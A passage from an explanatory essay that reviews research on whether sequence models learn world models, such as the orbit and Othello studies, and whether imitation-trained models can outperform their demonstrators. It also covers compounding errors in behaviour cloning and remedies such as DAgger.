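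The theorem shows that agents of this kind need a world model to be competent, but not that training will produce that competence. Richens and colleagues infer that training such an agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment, so if learning the model is infeasible, training the agent is too.

The theorem also leaves open what form the model takes. It applies both to an agent that plans and to a giant table listing the best action for every goal and history, just as a table of products can be used to multiply without calculating. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

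The theorem is also hard to apply to text prediction. During pretraining, a model pursues no goals, and its output has no effect on which token comes next. A predictor close to the entropy floor has accurate probabilities for the next token, so it has a world model of text in roughly this sense. The dispute is whether it also represents what the text describes. A second result from Richens and colleagues does not help to show that it does. They prove that if an agent only has to bring about the right state in the very next step, we cannot infer anything definite about the probabilities from its choices, even if those choices are perfect.

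They also criticise intervention tests, which a network passes if it behaves sensibly after someone edits its internal representation of the world. They argue that assuming the network will behave sensibly already assumes it has a causal world model, so the reasoning risks being circular. This criticism applies to anyone who assumes the behaviour, but Li and colleagues measured it and could have found a different result.

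### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models almost always proposed legal turns, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets that do not exist, and the models handled detours badly. The models could give near-perfect directions on ordinary trips without a coherent map.

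Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked instead how a model generalises when it has to learn something new. Newton's law of gravitation let physicists calculate more than a planet's next position, such as the force on the planet. If a model has learned the law, a few examples of the force should be enough for it to work out the force in other cases. This is close to the thought experiment about Brahe's journal, except that the researchers could calculate the right answers.

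The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of either a week or six months. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

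The model's predictions for new solar systems were very accurate, with an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position, and it was still about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

The researchers tested what the model had learned with what they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow both. This probe examines a model's answers after fine-tuning, whereas the probes used on Othello-GPT read activations. The researchers created 100 datasets, each with 100 examples of a quantity that was a simple function of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset and compared its answers on new orbits. A model that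 relies on the Newtonian state should usually give similar answers for orbits in similar states. The transformer often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force itself, using the orbits of the solar system's eight planets with the true force given at 1% of the points. The model predicted the force poorly at the other points. For comparison, they gave the true state to a very simple method that looks up the two most similar labelled points, and it predicted the forces well.

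Finally, they fine-tuned the transformer on the strength of the force in a much larger set of solar systems and ran a symbolic regression on its predictions. This is a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated it on five samples, which they called galaxies:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
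| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, and r is the distance between planet and star. Three of the formulas do not include r. The same search returned the true law all five times when the researchers ran it on the predictions of the simple comparison method.

The table is good evidence that the transformer's predictions do not follow Newton's law. It is weak evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each of the five samples. Each galaxy was a random draw from the same test set, and all the predictions came from the same fine-tuned model. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so if the predictions follow no simple law, small differences between samples can change which formula it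 returns.

One part of the test was also unfair for any predictor, because the training orbits contained almost no information about a planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star. But the model failed even without this problem. In the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet, which removed the effect of its mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses and gave it two labelled points from every trajectory. The search then returned m₁/exp(r), which is simpler but still wrong.

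A small experiment with three commercial models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) gave mostly poor results as well. Each model saw 450 positions of a planet and 10 values of the force, and had to fill in the remaining values without being told that they were forces. Any of these models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so the experiment tested whether they would recognise when to apply it. It covered only five solar systems, and the models are now well behind the best available.

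### Othello again, with a different test

Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned models on 100 labelled examples at a time. They then checked whether lists of moves that lead to the same board got the same label, and whether lists that lead to different boards sometimes got different labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 on the first check and 0.62 on the second. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned in the same way, scored 0.71 and 0.84.

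By this measure, training on Othello had made the transformer worse at telling boards apart, partly because it tended to group boards with the same legal moves. It scored 0.46 at distinguishing such boards and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned another kind of network to write out the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Next-token training directly rewards a model for getting the legal moves right, but it rewards getting the rest of the board right only because those squares affect later moves.

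This need not conflict with the successful edits to Othello-GPT or with the result that transformers keep information about later tokens, because the tests measure different things. A probe or an edit can find the board if it is anywhere in the activations. Fine-tuning on only 100 examples tends to pick up whatever is most prominent there, which in a model trained to predict legal moves is plausibly the set of legal moves. Vafa and colleagues note that if several descriptions of the state are readable from the activations, a standard probe cannot show which of them the model relies on.

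The paper's own data also show that the board representation is useful. The transformers were fine-tuned to classify whether black or white had more discs, which depends on the board and not on the legal moves. The transformer trained on Othello games was right 95.6% of the time, and the untrained one 75.4%. When the task was to identify which half of the board held more black discs, the scores were 96.5% and 85.5%. So the Othello-trained model had learned a good deal about the board, even though it looked worse when it had to generalise from a few random labels. Across different kinds of network, higher scores on the bias test went with higher scores on these tasks, but the correlation was only about 0.5 for the task of classifying which colour had more discs.

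Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the inductive bias test is also limited because someone has to propose a world model to test for. A low score shows that the trained model does not generalise according to that world model, but does not show what it does instead.

### An ellipse or a force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit model had failed to learn Newton's law. They identified three features of its design and changed each one.

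One problem was how the coordinates were tokenized. Each of the 7,000 bins for a coordinate starts with its own random vector, so the model has to learn the geometry of space from the data, even that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues took the trained model that Vafa and colleagues had released and looked for a direction in its token vectors that matched the true coordinate. The best fit had an R² of 0.86, which is enough to tell left from right, but a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. Without accurate positions, a model cannot work out distances, let alone a force that depends on the square of the distance.

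In small experiments on sine waves, the quality of this map followed a simple rule:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data if the map is to stay equally good. More data helped less and less at larger scales, while using fewer bins helped a great deal. But bins that are too wide make the predictions imprecise. The alternative is to drop the tokens and have the model read and predict the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions are similar from the start.

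Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that they worked worse than tokens. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to errors that build up during generation. When they gave a model 50 true positions and had it generate the next 50, small early errors accumulated, and the predicted planet soon fell into the star or flew off to infinity. The model had seen only correct contexts during training, which used teacher forcing. To address this, they added random noise to the earlier positions during training while keeping the correct target. A moderate amount worked best, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on orbits whose average radius ranged from 0.5 to 2. With the noise tuned, continuous coordinates did better than tokens at every amount of data tested. Without noise, they could do worse than tokens when there was a lot of data, as in the original study.

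The model now predicted well, but it still did not represent the force precisely. That depended on how far back it could look. Liu and colleagues trained models with different context lengths and used linear probes to search their activations for two sets of quantities. One was the strength and direction of the force. The other described the shape and orientation of the ellipse that the planet follows. The best fits (R²) were roughly:

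| Context | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, a model can fit an ellipse to the past and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. With two, it cannot see enough of the curve. It can still calculate the next position from the force, because over a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

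and the acceleration depends on the distance and direction of the star. Liu and colleagues call the models Keplerian and Newtonian.

The Keplerian model predicted orbits better than the Newtonian one. Longer contexts gave lower errors because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. A model can therefore reach low loss on orbits without learning the law of force, and in this experiment reducing the loss further favoured the ellipse. Liu and colleagues obtained the Newtonian model by withholding information that would have improved its predictions.

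They describe a short context as a minimal assumption that nature follows local rules. But choosing exactly two positions draws on the knowledge that Newton's equation is second-order, so position and velocity together determine what happens next. The choice also relied on every star in their data having the same mass. In the original study, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest, and a model limited to two positions could not have determined how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls. A third position would in principle supply that information, and a model that used it would be closer to discovering gravity than one trained only on stars of equal mass.

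The evidence for both models comes from linear probes, which have the weaknesses that the Othello experiments exposed. Even in the "wrong" model, which mostly fits ellipses, a probe could recover the force with a fit of about 0.9. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe finds only what someone knows to look for, and that finding the force in a network's activations is not the same as finding Newton's equation. Probes also can't show whether their Newtonian model would do better at the tasks the original model failed.

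An ellipse is a shortcut in a different sense from the lookup on the path-star task, because it correctly describes the orbit of a single planet and fails only outside that case, for example when a second planet comes close or a spacecraft fires its engine. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model with the underlying mechanism could handle such unfamiliar cases. This is reasonable in physics, where the same force governs all these cases, but their experiments did not test it.

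Whether a predictor learns the ellipse or the force depends on its design and on what else it has to predict. A general law of force has no advantage if the data contain only single planets. But if they also include comets that pass close to planets, double stars and falling stones, one law could lower the loss on all of them, while an ellipse would help with only a few. By the reasoning about rare skills, the law would then be a better use of the model's limited capacity, if training can find it.

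## Can an imitator outperform the people it imitates?

A model may have learned the rules behind its data and still only do what the people in the data would have done. Human performance doesn't limit how well a model can do on its training objective, but that objective measures prediction, and people who use a model usually care about something else, such as how many chess games it wins. There is a simple argument that a model trained this way can't outperform its demonstrators on these other measures. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so a perfectly trained model would produce what its demonstrators produce. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes this as a prevailing view and disputes it.

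*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proves a version of the argument. In its theorem, several experts (the paper's word for the demonstrators, however weak) supply equal shares of the answers to every question, and a model learns the mixture exactly. If a program then picks each answer with the probability the model gives it, the model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score. The proof is correct, but it assumes the program picks answers this way, and a program can pick them differently.

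### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose that in a chess position 60% of players find the best move, and the other 40% split evenly among eight worse ones. A model that has learned these frequencies gives the best move a probability of 60% and each of the others 5%. If it picks moves at random with these probabilities, it finds the best move 60% of the time, as the players do, but if it always plays the most probable move, it finds the best one every time. If every position is like this one, the model never errs, although the players it learned from err 40% of the time.

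A model that always plays its most probable move can find the best move even when most players miss it. If 20% of players find the best move and 10% make each of eight different mistakes, the model plays the best move. But if 60% of players make the same mistake and 40% find the best move, the model makes that mistake every time and does worse than the players, who get the position right 40% of the time.

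A setting called the sampling temperature, written τ, covers the range between these two ways of picking. The program raises each probability pᵢ to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σ pⱼ^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as the model learned them. Lower temperatures favour the more probable options, and close to 0 the program nearly always takes the top one. In the two examples, the model finds the best move this often:

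| Temperature | Scattered mistakes | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40% | 43% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 31% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |

The weights are the same in every row, so the temperature adds no knowledge.

### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a low enough temperature beats its best expert exactly when the model's most probable answers do. They prove that this happens in two simple cases. In the first, a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. In the second, several experts are each perfect in one area and guess everywhere else, and the test covers at least two of the areas. In both cases the mistakes are random, so they are spread across the wrong answers. The theory assumes unlimited data and experts who all face the same questions. The second assumption fails in chess, because after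 about 15 moves nearly every game is unique and the model has to generalise from similar positions.

The researchers took about a billion games from the chess website Lichess and trained 50-million-parameter transformers on those between players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models received the games as strings of characters, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 300 games against Stockfish at three levels, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

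At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. At higher temperatures, they no longer outperformed the best players in their data. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed that rating at any temperature.

The researchers then looked at which moves had improved. They took positions from 100 games played by the model capped at 1,000 and had Stockfish judge the moves that the model would pick at different temperatures:

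| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain per move was only about two percentage points, but in some positions it was more than five. This fits the common view that weak players play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. Even at the lowest temperature, the model missed Stockfish's first choice 70% of the time. In many positions, most players evidently did not choose the best move.

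An earlier study of human chess, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), offers mixed evidence. It trained models called Maia, each on players from one narrow rating band. Each model was usually best at predicting players one band above its own, as one would expect if averaging removes some errors. But the models also predicted human blunders better than a chess engine did. Some blunders must therefore be common enough to be the most probable move, and lowering the temperature would make a model play them more often.

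Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the 1,500 model to a lack of variety in its data. For positions that came up more than 100 times in a million games, they measured how evenly the players' choices were spread over the legal moves. Choices were most varied in the data capped at 1,000 and least varied in the data capped at 1,500. In their view, a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but a 1,500 player does not resemble a 2,000 player in the same way.

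This is plausible, but there are only three datasets, and the measure covers only common positions, which are mostly openings. The two successful models both ended up near 1,500, so it may also be that a small model that is never shown the board cannot play much better than that, whatever its data. Better evidence for the role of variety comes from an artificial classification task in which the researchers set how much the experts differed. In that task, the model beat the best expert when the experts' errors varied a lot and the temperature was low.

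Lower temperatures also raised the scores of several language models on questions about Wikipedia passages. That experiment did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text, so it shows only that a low temperature helps. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

### Learning from specialists

The theorem that rules out beating the best expert at a temperature of 1 also assumes that every expert answers every question equally often, but real writers write more about some subjects than others. Suppose a lawyer is always right about law and always wrong about medicine, and a doctor is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 50%. If each of them writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that learns from both will score 90%, even at a temperature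 of 1.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. They distinguish it from skill denoising, in which scattered errors average out, and from skill generalization, in which a model combines what different experts know to answer questions none could answer alone. To test all three, they created an invented world by replacing the names in a network of real facts with fictional ones. They then simulated experts who knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. The experts wrote paragraphs about what they believed, and the researchers fine-tuned language models on these paragraphs and asked them to complete facts.

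In the denoising test, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts. GPT-2 learned from all of them and got more than 80% right when it gave its most probable answer, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. On a typical fact, about 20 experts were right and the other 80 held many different false beliefs, so the true answer was the most common one.

In the selection test, each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas, and wrote mostly about those areas. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. It fell when the experts wrote more about things they didn't know. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat both only if, on average, the one who is better on a question also writes more about it. This condition probably holds for surgery and patent law, but it may not hold for subjects where people with mistaken beliefs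 write more than those who know better.

Generalization was harder. One expert might know who wrote a certain novel and another where that author was born, though neither knows where the writer of the novel was born. The researchers trained a model with a billion parameters on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts, each of which a single expert could work out. They then tested it on two-step facts that required combining two experts' knowledge. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as naming the most common answer of the right kind. Rephrasing the single facts raised the model's score to 37%. The model could recall nearly all the single facts, so most of its errors came from failing to combine them.

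When the model wrote out the intermediate step, the author's name, it got over 60% right. Abreu and colleagues note that writing out this step turns generalization into selection, because some expert can answer each half of the question. They acknowledge that their framework leaves out "skill discovery," which presumably covers abilities that a model cannot assemble from what its sources already know. Kepler's step from Brahe's positions to an ellipse seems to be an example.

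### Asking for a win

The transcripts in the chess experiment gave each game's result at the end, so it couldn't affect the prediction of any move. If the result comes first, as in the records Tom Shlomi had in mind, a user can write "White wins" before the first move and let the model continue. Researchers call this conditioning on an outcome.

In the earlier example, players choose move A 60% of the time and win half of those games. They choose move B the other 40% of the time and win three quarters of those. A model that imitates the players wins 60% of its games. A model conditioned on winning plays each move half the time and wins 62.5%. Always playing B would win 75%.

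The general rule multiplies the probability p(a) of each action by its success rate Q(a), relative to the average success rate V:

p₊(a) = p(a) · Q(a) / V

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact conditioning on success never makes results worse but may hardly improve them. For a single decision, the relative gain equals the variance of the actions' success rates, weighted by how often people choose each action, divided by the square of the average success rate. In the example, this is 0.015/0.36, or about 4%, which raises the success rate from 60% to 62.5%. If two equally popular options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%, a hundredth of the gain from always choosing the better option.

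Conditioning on success also leaves rare actions rare. No action's success rate can exceed 1, so conditioning can multiply its probability by at most 1/V, where V is the average success rate. If players win 60% of their games and one in 1,000 of them finds a move that always wins, a model conditioned on winning will play that move about 1.7 times in 1,000. Lowering the temperature would make the move even rarer, because it makes common moves more likely.

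The gains can add up over many steps. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) trained a transformer on random walks through a network, with each step labelled by the reward still to come, which was higher the sooner the walk reached the goal. When asked for the highest possible reward, the model found the shortest routes, even though the walks in the data were not directed toward the goal. On simulated robots, the method usually did about as well as plain imitation of the best-scoring part of the data, so in those tasks the labels may have done little more than identify the better demonstrations.

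Players' ratings can serve as labels too. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) put both players' ratings at the start of each game, so that a user could ask for stronger or weaker play. Their model, Allie, learned only from human games. It played roughly evenly against opponents rated 2,500 when it searched ahead using its own predictions, but did worse without the search. A label helps only if the model has learned to use it. In *ChessGPT* (2023), changing the rating in the prompt barely changed the quality of the moves.

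Conditioning on success fails when the success came from luck. Suppose a safe choice always pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 once in 100 times and otherwise loses 10. Every record that ends with a gain of 10 contains the gamble, so a model asked for 10 will gamble, and lose 9.8 on average. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows with a gambling example that the problem remains even with infinite data. Russo's proof still holds, because the gamble does give the best chance of gaining 10. The mistake is treating a gain of 10 as success, and Russo warns that setting a threshold for the reward can change the goal in this way. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), methods that condition on a requested reward find the best strategy only if chance plays almost no part or the requested reward matches what the best strategy achieves. In this example, a model asked for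 5 would make the safe choice.

It is also unclear what a model will do when asked for an outcome that the data do not contain. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) constructs a case with no randomness in which the recorded runs score at most 1, but a combination of their parts would score 2. If a model asked for 2 responds as it would to a request for 1, the nearest score in the data, that request does not favor the right first action, because the runs that scored 1 started in different ways. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) likewise found that the method had limited ability to choose a better action than those recorded for the same situation.

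On some Atari games, such as Seaquest, Chen and colleagues got better play by asking their model for higher scores than any in its training data. But success with somewhat higher scores doesn't guarantee success with requests much further from the data. For example, a user could start a document with the title of a famous unsolved problem and the words "a complete and correct proof". No training document continues such an opening with a real proof of that problem, so the model might write a real proof or only something that looks like one.

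### Does human supervision leave a floor?

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, argues for a permanent limit. He claims that a system that learns only from human signals will keep some error however large the model and however much data it gets. In his model, every question has a true answer that the learner never sees. It sees only a human signal, such as a label, a ranking or a piece of text, which depends on the true answer but may distort it. His main theorem makes three assumptions:

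- Everything the learner finds out about the true answers comes through the human signal.
- With enough data, training finds a predictor that fits the human signals as well as possible.
- Any such predictor falls short of the best possible one, judged against the true answers, by at least some amount γ greater than zero.

According to the theorem, the learner's error stays at least γ above the lowest possible error. This result follows almost entirely from the third assumption, that the best imitation of people is worse than the truth. The theorem adds only that a learner which becomes the best imitation will be worse than the truth.

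The paper restates the result in six branches of theory, and the versions vary in quality. In one, the paper correctly points out that no learner can tell from people's signals which of two answers is true if people would give the same signals either way. Another version, about RL from human feedback, is wrong as stated. There the paper claims that if human judgements are more biased about some behaviours than others, training on them must produce worse behaviour than training on the truth. But a bias that only exaggerated how good the best behaviour is would still leave that behaviour ranked first.

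Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't conflict with the chess results, because its error floor is relative to the truth, not to the best human. If every expert is wrong 40% of the time and the model's error rate stays at 10% forever, the model still outperforms all of them.

If we score a model by whether its most probable answer is right, only the shared mistakes in the chess example create a floor. When people's errors are scattered, the most common answer is the true one, so the third assumption fails and there is no floor. Rodriguez Dominguez counts random noise in people's labels among the causes of a floor, but this noise averages out with enough data. If 60% of people share a mistake, the most common answer is false, and more data from the same people will only make the model more confident in it. The theorem covers this case, where averaging doesn't remove the error.

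The experiments give the theory little support. In one, small models were trained to predict which of two responses people had preferred. They were right 40% to 44% of the time when trained on human choices alone, and 44% to 47% when a signal from another language model was added. Random guessing would score 50%, so something other than missing information must have gone wrong. Accuracy was also still generally rising with more data, so the models did not appear to have reached a floor on error. The largest of the three went from 35% with 2,000 training pairs to 46% with 16,000.

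In another experiment, a scoring model standing in for human supervision picked the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem 69.6% of the time. When the researcher replaced its scores with a signal indicating whether the final answer was correct, accuracy necessarily rose to 100%, since the signal identified the correct solution. A similar test on computer code gave 48.1% and 100%, but the "human" scorer in that test had learned to judge style, so there was little reason to expect it to detect whether a program worked. Neither result shows that a better model trained on human signals would be limited to the same accuracy.

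Rodriguez Dominguez accepts that outside signals, such as the results of running a program, can lower the floor or remove it. Human text already contains many such results, because people write down what their programs printed, where a planet stood and who won a game. On such subjects, the text may be enough to correct a mistake that most writers share. A model that imitates the writers will repeat the mistake if nothing in the text contradicts it.

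## Does predicting recorded behaviour teach a model to act and to keep learning?

An imitator can fail even when its demonstrators made no mistakes. Recordings of careful drivers mostly show cars near the middle of the lane, so the imitator learns what drivers do there. Once it is driving, its own steering determines what it sees next. If it turns slightly too late, the car drifts towards the kerb, where the recordings contain few examples. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, which can take the car even further from the situations in the recordings.

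Pretraining leaves the same gap, because teacher forcing trains the model only on contexts that people wrote, but a model that generates text has to continue from its own output.

### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a run has T steps, and the cloner picks the wrong action a fraction ε of the time in the situations its demonstrator reaches. The bound follows from two observations:

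1. Until its first mistake, the cloner stays on the demonstrator's path, so the chance that it makes any mistake during the run is at most Tε.
2. After a mistake, it may face situations it knows nothing about. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which adds at most T mistakes.

Multiplying the two gives

expected extra mistakes ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

With an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the bound is 0.1 mistakes for a run of 100 steps and 10 mistakes for a run of 1,000 steps, so a run ten times as long has a bound a hundred times as high.

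Some tasks really do show this quadratic growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a model learns to predict each output from the correct previous one. When it has to use its own previous output instead, the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

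The running parities in the parity experiments would behave this way. Each entry copies or flips the one before it, so after one error the entries stay wrong until a second error reverses the first. With ε at 1% and T at 100, the model gets about one entry in 100 wrong when it sees the correct previous entries, but about 29 when it generates the whole sequence.

The growth is slower if mistakes are easy to repair. Ross and colleagues prove that if a demonstrator who took over after any mistake would lose at most u, the total extra loss is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to the length. But here ε has to be the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches, so the learner, and not only a good driver, has to know how to steer back from the kerb.

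### LeCun's argument about language models

In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made a similar argument about language models. He assumed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, and that the model cannot recover. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still acceptable is then (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, this is about 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000.

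The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and permanent. The table below shows how much the result changes when either assumption fails. In every row, a run that is on course has an average 1% chance of a slip at each step.

| Kind of error | Still on course after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and permanent | 37% | 0.004% |
| Permanent, but all in one run out of ten, at 10% per step | 90% | 90% |
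| Independent, with a 20% chance of recovery at each later step | 95% | 95% |

A model's errors in text are unlikely to be independent. A model that cannot do long multiplication will fail on most long multiplications but may write a whole page of simple narrative without a mistake. A model can also sometimes recover from an error by writing that its last step was wrong and redoing it. It can learn this from text in which people correct themselves, although published prose and code mostly leave out the drafts in which writers made their corrections.

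It is also unclear what counts as an error. If an author wrote "big" and the model writes "large", the model's output differs from the recorded text but isn't wrong. The error rate in LeCun's formula is therefore far lower than the rate at which a model fails to predict the next token.

The formula does show that a model unable to correct itself would need an error rate of no more than 0.001% per step to have a 37% chance of completing 100,000 steps.

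### When cloning avoids the growth

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study how good a cloner becomes after a given number of demonstrations. In the older analysis, n demonstrations reduce the error rate per step to roughly 1/n, so a mistake is still more likely in a longer run. Foster and colleagues show that with the logarithmic loss, which is used in pretraining, the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run can fall to roughly 1/n, whatever the run's length.

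By the chain rule, minimising the log loss on each step also fits the probability of the whole run. A model trained to imitate a demonstrator follows the same path as the demonstrator until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them chooses the actions.

In the simplest case, where the learner chooses among N possible policies (rules for choosing actions), its score falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

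8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

Here R is the highest possible total score, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ at 1%, the shortfall is at most about 1.5% of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. If each step can earn a point, R grows with the length of the run, so the maximum shortfall grows in proportion to the length, not to its square.

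This result requires that one of the available policies match the demonstrator exactly, that the demonstrator always act the same way in the same situation, and that the learner use the same weights at every step, as transformers do.

Writers don't meet the second condition, because the same person could continue a sentence in many ways. For demonstrators like this, the shortfall generally shrinks only as 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. If every step is scored, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues prove that this worst case applies even to learners that can query the demonstrator during training.

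Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the theory. They trained expert networks, then trained imitators of the same architecture on the experts' runs. For a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game Beamrider, the imitators' shortfall did not grow significantly with the length of the run, after scores were rescaled so that length alone made no difference. The shortfall did grow in a text task that required closing a string of open brackets in the right order. They suggest that longer strings require a more complex network to represent the expert. The expert's weights grew larger with length, which supports this explanation, but weight size is only an indirect measure of complexity.

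The first condition is also doubtful for language models, since no model is likely to represent the distribution of all text on the internet exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. If the best available model's distribution over whole sequences is at a squared distance of ε² from the true one, next-token training can produce a model whose squared distance is about ε² times the sequence length, up to the maximum possible value.

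The training data contain enough information to avoid this growth, but the method that does so takes too much computation to use in practice. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has the same problem in the worst case. For one simple class of models, they show that no efficient algorithm can do much better if a standard conjecture in cryptography holds.

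Rohatgi and colleagues mention LeCun among those who have speculated that compounding errors are a fundamental limitation. Their theorems support a weaker claim than LeCun's formula does. They show that errors can grow with length when a model cannot represent its source, but not that they must. They also do not establish how fast errors grow in any actual language model.

### Corrections on the learner's own path

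The usual remedy is to collect examples in the situations the learner itself reaches. Ross and colleagues call their version DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner is first trained to copy some demonstrations. It then acts by itself while the demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The researchers add these answers to the data, train the learner on everything collected so far, and repeat.

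They tested this on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. A human provided about 1,000 examples per lap, and a simple linear controller learned to steer from the image. With ordinary cloning, extra laps did not reduce falls, because most laps were very similar and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds.

In a version of Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned player often ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, because its training data had no examples of getting out of that position. DAgger added such positions to the training data, and the player learned to get free.

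The gain was smaller on a task closer to text prediction. The model read handwritten words one character at a time, using its guess for the previous character as a clue. It got 82% of characters right without this clue, 83.6% when it had trained with the correct previous character, and 85.5% with DAgger. Ross and colleagues point out that the model's earlier output affected only a small part of its input.

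These gains probably don't contradict Foster and colleagues' finding that, under their conditions, asking the demonstrator for help cannot improve the worst case. A linear controller working from a tiny image probably could not reproduce a human's steering exactly, so the first of those conditions would not have been met. Foster and colleagues also expect such help to be useful in practice on particular problems.

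Developers can't ask the person who wrote a web page what they would have written after a model's mistake, but they can add noise to the training contexts. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues kept their predicted planets in orbit this way. Developers can also train the model on its own attempts, as RL does. Compounding error is therefore mainly a problem for base models, and a weaker objection to systems that have had a lot of practice with their own output.

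### When the demonstrator knew something the record leaves out

A cloner can also go wrong when its predictions are perfect. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box contains the prize and always opens that one. The record shows which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told.

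A model trained on this record learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize, which is the best possible prediction about the expert. But if the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, when the true chance is 50%. It treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, because the expert's choice was always such evidence in the data.

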